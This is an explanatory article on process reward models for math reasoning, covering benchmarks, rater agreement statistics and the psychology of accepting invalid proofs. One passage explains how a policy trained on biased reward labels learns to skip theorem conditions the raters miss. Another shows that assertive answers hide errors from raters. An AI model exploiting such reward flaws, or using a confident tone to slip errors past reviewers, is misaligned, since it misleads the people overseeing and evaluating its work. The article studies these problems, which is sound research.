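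Among solutions with the right final answer, the experts found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench, and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, another set of Olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models from 2024, and newer models may well do better. But the error rate rose with difficulty for every model tested. This matters for labels from sampled continuations, where a right answer counts as a sign that the steps before it were good.

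ProcessBench scores a PRM by combining two accuracies. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first error, and b is the share of sound solutions that it accepts in full, the score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The F1 score is low if either share is low. For example, one PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s continuation labels accepted 95.0% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones. The two shares average about 50%, but the F1 is 7.7%.

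### Raters' labels compared with automatic ones

The Qwen team used the new test to compare sources of labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, it trained one PRM on raters' labels from PRM800K, one on labels from a large language model instructed to check every step, and one on labels from continuations. The table gives each PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench and how often it chose a right answer from eight solutions to problems from seven other test sets.

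| Source of labels | Training samples | F1 on ProcessBench | Right answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Raters' labels gave the best results at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. PRM800K contains only MATH problems, but on the harder Omni-MATH problems, the PRM trained on it found the first error in 29.8% of flawed solutions, compared with 22.3% for the model judge's labels and 12.1% for continuations. Experts made the benchmark, so part of this lead could come from their agreeing with raters on what counts as an error. The PRM still missed or misplaced the first error in most flawed solutions.

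The order is reversed in the last column, where all the differences are small and simple majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. One reason is that best-of-8 gives full credit for a right answer with bad reasoning. A PRM that correctly rejects such a solution may lose a point if it then picks one with a wrong answer. On the ProcessBench solutions that had right answers and wrong steps, the PRM trained on raters' labels found the error in 38.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.8% for a PRM built from the same model but trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels.

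This explains why best-of-8 can favour the weaker checker, but not why raters' labels helped so much in OpenAI's tests and not at all in Qwen's. One likely cause is the number of solutions, since OpenAI's PRM had up to 1,860 to choose from and its lead grew with the number available. Another is that the raters for PRM800K had read solutions by GPT-4, while Qwen's test used solutions by a much smaller model that may make different mistakes. The Qwen team also found that several published PRMs work much like ORMs, mostly ignoring the steps when they choose a solution. In more than 40% of solutions, their lowest score fell on the last step, which usually contains the answer.

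Developers have moved towards automatic labels because human labelling is expensive. *StepWiser* (2025) calls the intensive labelling behind PRM800K generally infeasible for larger and harder datasets, though *SCAN* (2025) notes that automatic labels from continuations contain a lot of noise. Generating continuations also takes computing time, which Luo and colleagues reduced by using binary search. For a solution of 16 steps, with eight continuations at each point tested, checking every step takes 128 continuations, while the search takes about 32.

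The Qwen team's remedy was to combine two kinds of automatic label, keeping a solution only if the model judge and the continuations agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data in its main comparison. PRMs trained on the filtered data scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 78.3 with 72 billion, well above the 56.5 from raters' labels. The comparison isn't equal, because the team started from about 500,000 problems and PRM800K covers 12,000, but it shows that a developer can now train a better error-finder without paying anyone to label steps, at least for problems with known answers, which continuations need.

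### Errors that PRMs still accept

ProcessBench contains errors that models made on their own. For PRMBench, Song and colleagues instead had GPT-4o insert faults from their list, such as a missing condition or a theorem that doesn't apply, into fully correct solutions from PRM800K. The benchmark has 6,216 items. Five volunteers checked a tenth of them and found more than 92% of the changes correct, so a few of the remaining items probably have faulty labels.

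People scored 83.8 on this test and the best models 68.8, on a scale where random guessing scores 50. The best process reward model, the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter model, scored 68.2. It did fairly well on theorems used outside their domain (72.2) but poorly on missing conditions (60.3), where people scored 81.6.

Many PRMs were also strongly biased towards accepting steps. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B correctly classified 95.0% of the good steps but only 13.0% of the bad ones. If a developer used it as a reward, it would not penalise the policy for most of the inserted errors. Best-of-8 would not have revealed the problem. Song and colleagues ranked seven PRMs on PRMBench and on best-of-8, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.05, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

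### Step labels in current training

Researchers also used these benchmarks to test ordinary language models instructed to look for errors. On ProcessBench, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, more than any of the PRMs above. Zheng and colleagues attribute the success of such models to their ability to reason about a solution before judging it, whereas the PRMs they tested score each step immediately. These systems date from 2024 or early 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models check reasoning. The advantage of reasoning before judging has still shaped later practice.

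For problems with checkable answers, developers now largely reward the final answer and don't use human step labels. Some methods still score individual steps but derive the labels from verified final answers, as *StepWiser* does to train its judge. For proofs, developers have turned to models that grade against a rubric (a written marking scheme), such as the verifier in Shao and colleagues' DeepSeekMath-V2 and the grader that provided rewards for QED-Nano, another proof-writing model. Shao and colleagues' experts did not label individual lines of the proofs.

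Human step labels still have some uses. PRM800K remains a common training set for comparison, and it supplied the correct solutions that Song and colleagues altered. Human labels have a larger role in testing, because checking whether an automatic grader can find wrong steps requires solutions in which those steps are already marked. In ProcessBench, experts mark them, and a label is accepted as correct when three experts agree on it.

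## What agreement between raters shows

In ProcessBench, a label counts once three experts agree on it, and many collections of human judgements rely on a similar check. Checking agreement is convenient because it needs only a second rater, whereas measuring accuracy needs an answer key, which rarely exists for the steps of an informal proof. If two raters disagree about whether a step is valid, one of them is wrong, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether raters who agree are both right or both wrong.

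### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label, can be high simply because one label is common. Suppose two raters each mark 73.1% of steps correct, roughly the share in OpenAI's labelled data, but pick the steps at random. They will both mark a step correct 53.4% of the time (0.731²) and incorrect 7.2% of the time (0.269²), so they will agree on about 61% of steps by chance.

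Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two raters above agree on 80% of steps, kappa is (0.80 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.49, which is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The correction matters more as one label becomes more common. If each rater marks 95% of steps correct, they would agree on 90.5% of steps by chance, so a raw agreement of 90% is slightly below chance.

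Percent agreement and kappa differed widely on one of two rating tasks in Uesato and colleagues' experiments on school word problems. When raters had to find the first wrong step in solutions collected for training, they agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. When they had to decide whether a solution with the right final answer was free of mistakes, they agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. Kappa was lower on the second task because the raters chose between two answers and accepted nearly all the solutions, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Chance agreement was rare on the first task because there were many possible answers.

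The researchers attribute this to the fact that a solution with a wrong answer often contains one clear-cut mistake, while a flaw in a solution with a right answer can be more subtle. If so, raters agree least about trace errors, the mistakes that checking the answer cannot catch. The 92% figure is also slightly too high, because the team removed four of its 21 raters for agreeing with others less than 75% of the time and then measured agreement on the same solutions.

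### When only one rater objects

This much disagreement makes the error rates uncertain. Each published trace error rate is an average over two raters. The table also shows the share of solutions that both raters objected to and the share that at least one objected to.

| System | Both objected | Average | At least one objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right final answers, majority vote | 7.9% | 19.8% | 31.7% |
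| Imitating people, majority vote | 4.8% | 11.4% | 18.0% |
| Imitating people, then PRM for reward and choice | 0.5% | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| Imitating people, then ORM for reward and choice | 0.0% | 3.4% | 6.8% |

The systems rank in the same order in every column, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any single rate. In the last row, the two raters never objected to the same solution, so every trace error counted for the best system was in a solution that one rater marked as wrong and the other accepted.

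In the first row, exactly one rater objected to 23.8% of the solutions. If all of these objections were false alarms, the true share of flawed solutions could be 7.9%. If they were all correct, the share is at least 31.7%, and probably higher, because raters who miss that many flawed solutions will sometimes both miss the same one. On average, a rater objected to 19.8% of the solutions, and the other rater also objected to 40% of those. If every objection was correct and the raters missed flaws independently, each caught only 40% of the flawed solutions, and about half of all the solutions were flawed. Biologists use a similar argument to estimate how many fish are in a lake from the overlap between two catches.

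That estimate is probably too high, since at least one rater objected to a blank line. But it shows that 7.9% and 31.7%, which describe what two raters reported, are not limits on the true rate. How far the true rate differs from these figures depends on how often raters raise false alarms and how often they overlook the same mistake.

### How often experts agree on proofs

Expert raters can agree much more closely. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) collected 5,062 proofs written by six language models for 1,010 competition problems. The 13 raters had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and explained why in writing, following guidelines on how many omissions a correct proof could contain. They could decline to judge a proof that was too convoluted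 or outside their expertise, and could flag a verdict as uncertain, which they did for less than 3% of the proofs.

Two raters read about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of these. Since 43% of all the proofs were marked correct, chance agreement would be about 51%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.80. One rater acted as coordinator and looked into the disagreements. Some came from unclear instructions, which the team then improved, but most arose because one rater had overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not prevent. The raters largely shared a standard for correct proofs but did not always notice when a proof failed to meet it.

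Research mathematics is harder to judge. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to write problems from their own fields and grade models' solutions from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). To test the grading, the team had several people grade answers to 43 questions and compared the resulting 144 pairs of grades. The grades were identical in 56.2% of pairs and within one point in 89.6%. The paper's main text calls agreement high, at about 90%, which counts grades within one point as agreement. Two people picking grades evenly at random would give identical grades 25% of the time and be within one point of each other 62.5% of the time.

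The mathematicians who rated the solutions also answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but 74.0% on whether the solution contained a conceptual error and 70.4% on calculation errors. Agreement was lowest, at 66.7%, on whether the solution contained "incorrect logic", the category closest to invalidity. If raters found incorrect logic in 40% of the solutions, for example, chance agreement would be 52% and kappa only about 0.31.

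Schmitt and colleagues found that some of these disagreements arose because the second rater marked a solution wrong without knowing that a theorem it cited exists and applies. The benchmark's official grades come from the author of each problem, who should make this mistake less often. A second rater who knows less can therefore lower agreement without showing that the first rater was wrong.

Agreement also depends on which raters a developer compares. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), human experts judged models' solutions to 11 graduate-level proof problems in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Kappa ranged from 0.48 for one pair of experts to 0.83 for another. These values are rough because there were so few problems, but a developer who had tested only one pair could have called the labels mediocre or very good, depending on the pair. The experts also disagreed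 systematically with a language model that judged the same proofs, especially when a proof was wordy or nearly complete.

### Resolving disagreements

A more expensive approach is to have raters keep reviewing each other's work until they agree. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, did this for 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems. They employed 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through one round of annotation and three rounds of review. Annotating a solution took 90 minutes on average and each review took 63, whereas OpenAI's instructions allowed about 30 seconds per step.

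The annotators had to check that every condition of a cited theorem held. If a solution covered a case with the phrase "by a similar argument", they had to confirm that the argument applied to that case. One solution included the claim that two polynomials had the same coefficients when it showed only that they were equal at one point. The annotators caught this error, but a language model that checked the same step accepted it.

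Repeated review should remove many oversights, which caused most of the disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus. But the final labels are weak evidence of how reliable the first readings were, because a review that settles disagreements also removes them from the record. Four readings are also not equivalent to four separate votes, because a reviewer starts from an existing annotation and may accept its account of a step, and all the annotators worked with the same official solutions and instructions.

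Outside mathematics, raters may not even be able to say where an argument or plan first goes wrong. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) studied instructions for everyday tasks, such as selling a share in a jointly owned apartment. They took the idea of a first failure from process reward models, but found such failures hard to locate automatically because nobody carries out the steps and sees what happens. A generated procedure for the apartment sale left out the 30 days the other owners have to decide whether to buy. No single step is false, and the omission could be attributed to the step before it or the step after it.

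Chang and colleagues therefore asked only whether a procedure contained a critical failure anywhere, meaning a fault serious enough to keep the procedure from achieving its goal or make the instructions unusable. They developed the definition with human annotators and acknowledge that what counts as critical is subjective. On 200 examples, five language models matched the annotators' majority verdict between 76.5% and 83.0% of the time. A majority verdict doesn't show how divided the annotators were, so a model that disagreed with it may sometimes have agreed with a minority whose view was reasonable.

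### From agreement to accuracy

High agreement is still useful evidence if it implies a low error rate. Dekoninck and colleagues calculated such a rate for their raters. Suppose that each rater errs on a share p of the proofs and that the errors are independent, so one rater's mistake makes the other's no more likely. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

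The solution is p = 5%, and the team concluded that the labels contain little noise. The equation also has the solution p = 95%, because two people who were almost always wrong would agree as often as two who were almost always right. The agreement rate can't rule out this second solution, which is implausible because of what else is known about Olympiad competitors.

The assumption of independence does most of the work here. With only two possible labels, each disagreement contains exactly one error, so for any pair of raters

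average error rate = (disagreement rate) / 2 + (share of items on which both are wrong)

The first term, which double grading measures directly, is 4.8% for the Open Proof Corpus. The second term, the share of proofs that both raters got wrong, can't be measured from the grades, because those proofs look the same in the data as proofs that both got right. If the raters' errors are independent, this term is p², or about 0.3%.

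Suppose instead that 10% of the proofs contain a flaw that both raters overlook, and that the raters err independently on the remaining 90%. Each must then err on about 5.7% of that 90% to produce the observed disagreement. They still agree on 90.4% of the proofs, but each is wrong on about 15%, three times the published estimate. The agreement rate fits an error rate of 15% as well as it fits 5%, though nothing suggests that the true figure is 15%.

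An average error rate also doesn't show whether raters accepted incorrect proofs or rejected correct ones. If every disagreement arose because one rater overlooked an error, then all the mistakes were made on incorrect proofs. Taking 57% of the proofs as incorrect, and still assuming independence, each rater would have accepted about 9% of the incorrect proofs. That rate matters more for training than the 5% average, because it is the chance that an incorrect proof earns a reward.

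The raters shared some sources of error. They worked from the same reference solutions where these were available, and after several hundred proofs they began to see summaries by OpenAI's o4-mini that pointed out possible problems. The raters reported that the summaries helped them find errors faster and more accurately, but a summary that omitted a gap could lead two raters to miss it. To check for bias, the team compared how often human verdicts matched o4-mini's before and after the raters began seeing summaries, and found no significant difference. This makes a large effect unlikely, though the check could miss a small one. The team left the summaries out of its best-of-N experiments, where o4-mini also chose the proofs.

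Dekoninck and colleagues also treated the 90.4% as human accuracy when they tested language models as judges. GPT-5 matched the human labels 89.3% of the time with one attempt and 90.8% with a majority vote of five attempts, so they concluded that the best models judge proofs about as well as people. The models match a human rater about as often as another human rater would. But if a random 5% of the human labels were wrong, a judge that was always right would score 95%, not 90.4%. And a judge that missed the same errors as the raters would score higher than one that noticed them.

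### Two poor checkers that agree

Hard2Verify gives an example of checkers that agree with each other on most steps but miss most errors. Its experts judged 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect. When Pandit and colleagues asked language models to judge the same steps, GPT-4.1 accepted 98.2% of the correct steps but caught 14.1% of the incorrect ones. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98.4% and caught 10.1%.

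These rates mean that the two models agreed on at least 88% of the steps. Even if they caught entirely different errors, both must have accepted at least 1,044 correct steps and 591 incorrect ones. This minimum is close to the 90.4% agreement rate for the Olympiad competitors, even though each model missed more than 85% of the errors.

Kappa would not always reveal that both models miss nearly all the errors. If they caught different errors, kappa would be slightly below zero, and a developer would know that something was wrong. If they caught the same few errors, kappa could be as high as 0.84, which would correctly show only that their verdicts are closely related. Both models are old by current standards, and the calculation does not measure human raters' error rate. It applies equally to people, though, because it uses only the number of errors each checker missed.

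The models that write solutions can also share errors. Schmitt and colleagues noticed that different models sometimes took the same unjustified shortcut in a research problem, which could give a user a false sense of consensus. In the Open Proof Corpus, three of the four models tested as judges were least accurate when judging their own proofs, probably because whatever leads a model to write a bad argument also leads it to accept that argument. People can accept the same bad arguments for other reasons, such as a believable conclusion or a fluent style.

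### Adding more raters

If errors are independent, a developer can reduce them by collecting more labels and taking the majority. With three raters who each err 20% of the time, the majority is wrong if exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

So three mediocre raters together err only 10.4% of the time. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

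If the three raters all err on the same 20% of items, their majority vote is wrong on those items too. The table compares this case with one where the raters err independently and one in between, where all three err on the same 10% of items and err independently on the rest. Each rater is wrong on 20% of items in every case.

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
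| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 82% | 100% |
| Majority of 3 wrong | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| Majority of 5 wrong | 5.8% | 11.0% | 20% |
| Majority of 11 wrong | 1.2% | 10.0% | 20% |

The raters who agree least produce the most accurate majority verdict. In the middle column, extra raters soon stop helping because all raters get the same 10% of items wrong, so the majority's error can't fall below 10%. A developer who saw only the agreement rates would prefer the last column, even though paying for a second rater there doesn't reduce the error.

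Developers often screen raters by agreement, and this can have a similar effect. Uesato and colleagues admitted 21 of 91 candidates after a test on solutions where three of the researchers agreed about the first major mistake. The test surely removed many people who could not do the task. The team later dropped four more raters for low agreement, and a review of their work found that they had typically made mistakes where they disagreed with others. But the same screening would remove a rater who noticed errors that everyone else missed, and it cannot remove a mistake that the researchers and the raters share.

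A more sophisticated method weights raters by how reliable they seem. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate raters' error rates without an answer key. The calculation can start by treating the majority label for each item as provisionally correct. It then estimates how often each rater departs from those labels, recalculates the labels with more weight on the reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. If correct and incorrect steps are equally common, a rater with an error rate e gets the weight log((1 − e)/e). One rater who errs 5% of the time then outvotes three who each err 30% of the time, because the first has a weight of 2.94 and the other three have a combined weight of 3 × 0.847 = 2.54.

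The standard Dawid-Skene model also assumes that raters' labels are independent once the true label of a step is fixed, so that one rater's label carries no further information about another's. When raters share errors, the method can penalise the only one who is right. Suppose four raters judge a set of proofs, and three of them always overlook an unchecked condition that the fourth always notices. The method starts from the majority, so it counts the fourth rater's correct objections as errors. It then gives that rater less weight and the other three more.

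### What a reward model learns from wrong labels

Most training data for reward models has only one human label per step, so there is no majority vote to take. But a reward model gives similar scores to similar steps, which in effect combines their labels. If the raters' mistakes are random, the model can therefore become more accurate than the raters who labelled its training data.

Take a group of steps that look alike to the reward model, and let c be the share of them that are valid. If raters flip each label at random with probability e, the expected share of positive labels is

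(1 − e)c + e(1 − c) = e + (1 − 2e)c

The first expression adds the valid steps that raters label correctly to the invalid ones they accept by mistake. The second shows that if e is below one half, the expected label rises with c, so a group with a larger share of valid steps gets a higher score. With e = 0.2, a kind of step that is always valid gets an average label of 0.8, and one that is never valid gets 0.2. A reward model with enough examples can learn these averages, and a cutoff at 0.5 will then separate the two kinds perfectly, even though the raters got one label in five wrong.

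The noise makes training more expensive because more labels are needed. With e = 0.2, the difference between any two groups' average labels shrinks to 60% of its true size, and detecting it takes at least 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²). Collecting the extra labels is often cheaper than finding better raters. A similar effect may explain why Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model agreed more with raters' step labels than with its own training labels, since good steps that the training labels marked incorrect also appeared in successful solutions.

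The result depends on the flips being unrelated to the content of the steps. Suppose raters accept 90% of steps that apply a theorem without checking one of its conditions, because the omission is easy to miss, but only 80% of valid steps that are clumsily written. The average labels are then 0.9 for the invalid steps and 0.8 for the valid ones, so a reward model that learns them accurately will score the invalid steps higher. More labels will only reinforce this ranking, and a policy trained on the model's scores will learn to leave the condition unchecked.

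Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small model to judge proofs by rewarding it for matching human verdicts on 1,733 proofs. On new problems from the same kinds of competition, its single-attempt agreement with human labels rose from 70.7% to 83.8%. On problems from the Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, it rose only from 72.1% to 75.0%, which could be due to chance. The larger gain must partly reflect skill at finding errors, since the raters' labels are far from arbitrary. It may also reflect habits the model picked up from the raters. The test cannot separate the two because the same group of raters supplied its labels.

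## Why people accept invalid reasoning

Independent raters can still make the same mistake if the same feature of a solution misleads them. Psychologists have studied one such feature, a believable conclusion, since the 1920s. Research on how people read proofs and judge chatbots' answers points to other influences, including an author's reputation, a confident tone and a shortage of time. These experiments did not compare marking single steps with judging a whole solution, so their implications for step labels are mostly inferred.

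### Belief bias

A syllogism is an argument in which two premises and a conclusion relate three categories. For example:

*No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.*

The conclusion is true, since alcohol is addictive and is not a cigarette, but it doesn't follow from the premises. They imply that the cheap cigarettes are not addictive, but every addictive thing could still be an expensive cigarette. In that case both premises would be true and the conclusion false.

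Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable and to reject one because its conclusion is not. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, separated the influence of belief from that of logic by using two similar forms of argument:

- Valid: No A are B. Some C are B. Therefore, some C are not A.
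- Invalid: No A are B. Some C are B. Therefore, some A are not C.

The example above has the invalid form, with addictive things as A and cigarettes as C. Swapping the two categories keeps the form but changes the conclusion to "some cigarettes are not addictive", which few people believe. The same swap works on the valid form, so the researchers had four kinds of argument. Someone who used only logic would accept both valid kinds, and someone who used only belief would accept both believable kinds.

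In the first experiment, 24 students each judged one argument of each kind, usually within a short passage about current affairs. The researchers told them to treat everything in the passage as true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Two more experiments varied the order of the terms, the presentation and the instructions. The table gives the share of arguments that students accepted.

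| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, 22 of the 24 students accepted believable arguments, whether valid or invalid. The acceptance rate for invalid believable arguments is probably closer to two-thirds, because both later experiments were larger and found rates near that. For the third experiment, the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress that "yes" meant the conclusion followed from the passage alone. Students still accepted 67% of the invalid believable arguments, so confusion about the task is unlikely to explain much of the effect.

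One explanation, *selective scrutiny*, is that people accept conclusions they believe without checking the argument, and examine the argument only when they doubt the conclusion. Another, *misinterpreted necessity*, is that people do check the argument, but fall back on their beliefs when the premises neither prove nor rule out the conclusion. A third is that people imagine a situation that fits the premises, and look for a different one only if the conclusion seems false. A reader of the cigarette argument probably imagines a world with alcohol in it, where the conclusion holds, and has no reason to imagine a world where cigarettes are the only addictive things.

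Some of the students in the 1983 experiments thought aloud, which gave Evans and colleagues a way to test the first account. If that account were right, students should have turned to the premises much more often when they doubted the conclusion. But the share who never mentioned the premises fell only from 43% for believable conclusions to 38% for unbelievable ones. Evans and colleagues thought this difference was too small to explain the results.

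### Less skill or a lower bar

These accounts assume that a believable conclusion makes people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. People may instead be equally good at telling them apart but willing to accept weaker-seeming arguments when the conclusion is believable. Suppose that arguments vary in how strong they seem, that valid ones seem stronger on average by 0.65 standard deviations, and that a reader accepts any argument above some threshold. With a high threshold, the reader might accept 30% of invalid arguments and 55% of valid ones. With a low threshold, the same reader would accept 90% and 97%. The gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 7, although the reader's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments has not changed.

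*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) used a model of this kind to reanalyse 22 studies with 993 participants. The estimated distance between valid and invalid arguments was nearly the same for believable conclusions (0.62) as for unbelievable ones (0.67). The paper cautions that the average may hide groups whom belief affects in opposite ways. The model also can't distinguish whether people set a lower threshold for accepting believable conclusions or perceive all believable arguments as stronger.

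On either account, raters accept too many invalid arguments with believable conclusions, which is a problem for a developer who uses their verdicts as rewards. But the accounts suggest different remedies. If belief mainly lowers the threshold for accepting an argument, it should matter less when raters compare two arguments with equally believable conclusions. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) found no evidence of belief bias in its first two experiments, in which people saw two syllogisms together and had to say which was valid. Raters could compare alternative versions of a step in the same way, but this would help only if one of the versions was valid, because a rater who has to choose between two invalid steps will still reward one of them.

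Paying raters for accuracy may not reduce political bias in their judgements. *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning* (2023) found that people's ideology affected how they judged syllogisms about politics, but not those on other subjects. A preregistered second study gave the same result, and a bonus for correct answers did not reduce the effect.

Group discussion can make belief bias worse. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024), 239 Argentine students judged syllogisms either alone or in groups of three to five that had to reach a consensus. The groups did better on valid arguments but worse on the two invalid arguments with believable conclusions, getting an average of 0.99 right compared with 1.22 for people working alone. The analysis counted group members separately although each group gave one answer,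 so this difference is less certain than reported. In a second study, 115 students judged the arguments before, during and after a discussion, which significantly improved their answers only on valid arguments. Raters who talk until they agree may therefore accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and their agreement would hide the mistake.

### Belief bias in step labels

Marking steps separately should reduce belief bias in the middle of a calculation, where raters have few prior beliefs about whether a line such as 5x = 6x − 14 is true. A single step is also usually simple, and Trippas, Handley and Verde found in *The SDT model of belief bias* that believability affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones.

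Step labelling also encourages raters to read from premises to conclusion. Among students who thought aloud in the 1983 experiments, those who mentioned a premise before the conclusion accepted 54% of the invalid believable arguments, compared with 73% for those who mentioned only the conclusion and 78% for those who started with the conclusion and then turned to the premises. An error rate of 54% is still high, and because the students chose their own order, those who began with the premises may simply have been more careful.

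Marking individual steps is unlikely to help when the rater already believes what a step says. This is clearest in the last line of a solution, because OpenAI's raters saw the correct answer in advance. Raters of a proof usually know from the start that the theorem is true, so the conclusion is believable even if the argument is bad.

### Students as proof checkers

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), Annie and John Selden interviewed eight undergraduates at the start of a course on proof. The students read four arguments for the claim that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3. Only one was a proof. The students' first verdicts were right 46% of the time, about as often as guesses would be. By the end of the interviews, after rereading and discussing the arguments, 81% of their verdicts were right. The students evidently knew enough to find many of the errors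 but had not used that knowledge on a first reading.

One of the faulty arguments proved the converse of the claim, which was that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. An argument of this kind starts with a multiple of 3, say n = 3k, and shows that n² = 9k² = 3(3k²), so n² is also a multiple of 3. Every line is true and follows from the one before, but the argument assumes that n is a multiple of 3, which is what it had to prove.

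Marking single steps could make this mistake easier to miss, because a rater who compares each line only with the previous one will find nothing wrong. This is an inference, since the Seldens did not compare ways of marking, but their students said they checked arguments line by line and still tended to focus on surface features such as the algebra and overlook the structure. Instructions for marking single steps would therefore also have to tell raters to compare the beginning and end of the proof with the claim.

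### Overlooked errors and different standards

Experts can disagree about a proof even when they have all seen the same gap. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a short argument from undergraduate calculus. It derives the integral of 1/x from the rule for other powers of x, which can be written as

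∫ xᵏ dx = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) + c, for k ≠ −1

As k approaches −1, the fraction on the right approaches ln x, so the argument's conclusion is that the integral of 1/x is ln x + c. This is correct for positive x. But the argument depends on the limit of the integrals being the integral of the limit, which is not always true, and it includes no justification for this step.

Roughly a quarter of the mathematicians judged the proof valid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it an objection from other mathematicians, and most kept their verdict.

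That last result suggests a way to tell oversights from differences in standards: point out the error and see whether the rater's verdict changes. It should change if the rater overlooked the error, but pointing it out should make little difference if the rater already knew about the gap and considered it acceptable. More careful reading can correct an oversight, but raters who apply different standards need a common rule about what a proof may leave out.

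In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared the grades that a graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a language model gave to 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question in an undergraduate course at an American university. When the two human graders disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. When the model disagreed with the humans, it had often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than they did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes for using a different method from the instructor's.

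On the last part of the question, the human graders gave the same grade for solution quality 93% of the time, but each agreed with the model only 33% of the time. Different standards explain at least some of the disagreement with the model. People also make allowances when an early mistake affects later parts, and the model seldom did. If the researchers had not examined the disagreements, the figures could have looked like evidence that the humans had overlooked the same errors. The study covered one question in one course, and the model, OpenAI's o3-mini, is now old, so it gives little evidence about how well current models grade.

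The graders marked the five parts separately and still missed errors, so dividing up a proof does not by itself prevent oversights. Marking individual lines might prevent more of them, because graders would have to judge the faulty line, but the study didn't test this. When raters' standards differ, step labels show which line they disagree about. The labels don't settle whether that line needs more justification, and raters have to decide this again at every line.

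### An author's authority

*The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009) reports that, in some experiments, both students and research mathematicians found an argument more persuasive when they knew it came from an expert mathematician than when it was anonymous. The effect appeared when readers were already uncertain about the argument's status, and the paper proposes that authority matters only in such cases.

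An expert's reputation is reasonable evidence that an argument can be repaired, but it doesn't make the argument valid as written, and a step label is meant to record validity. A model's reputation might influence raters in the same way, especially on the hard steps where they are least sure. Having raters mark single steps would leave this influence in place unless it also made them more certain about the logic. Both of these claims are inferences, because the experiments measured how persuasive people found whole arguments.

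### Confident and fluent answers

A confident style can greatly affect how many errors raters report. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to write some answers cautiously and others authoritatively. Crowdworkers then looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table excludes answers in which the model refused the request.

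| Style | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where crowdworkers found the fewest. For every 100 cautious answers in which the researchers found an error, crowdworkers reported about 57, compared with about 9 for assertive answers. The researchers' labels are imperfect, and the answers differed in more than tone, since the cautious ones tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. But such a large difference is hard to attribute to length alone.

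Technical language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1% of the answers written in simple words and 4.4% of those written in technical language, while the researchers found errors in 25.0% and 18.6%. Crowdworkers missed most of the errors in both groups, but they did not miss a larger share in the technical answers.

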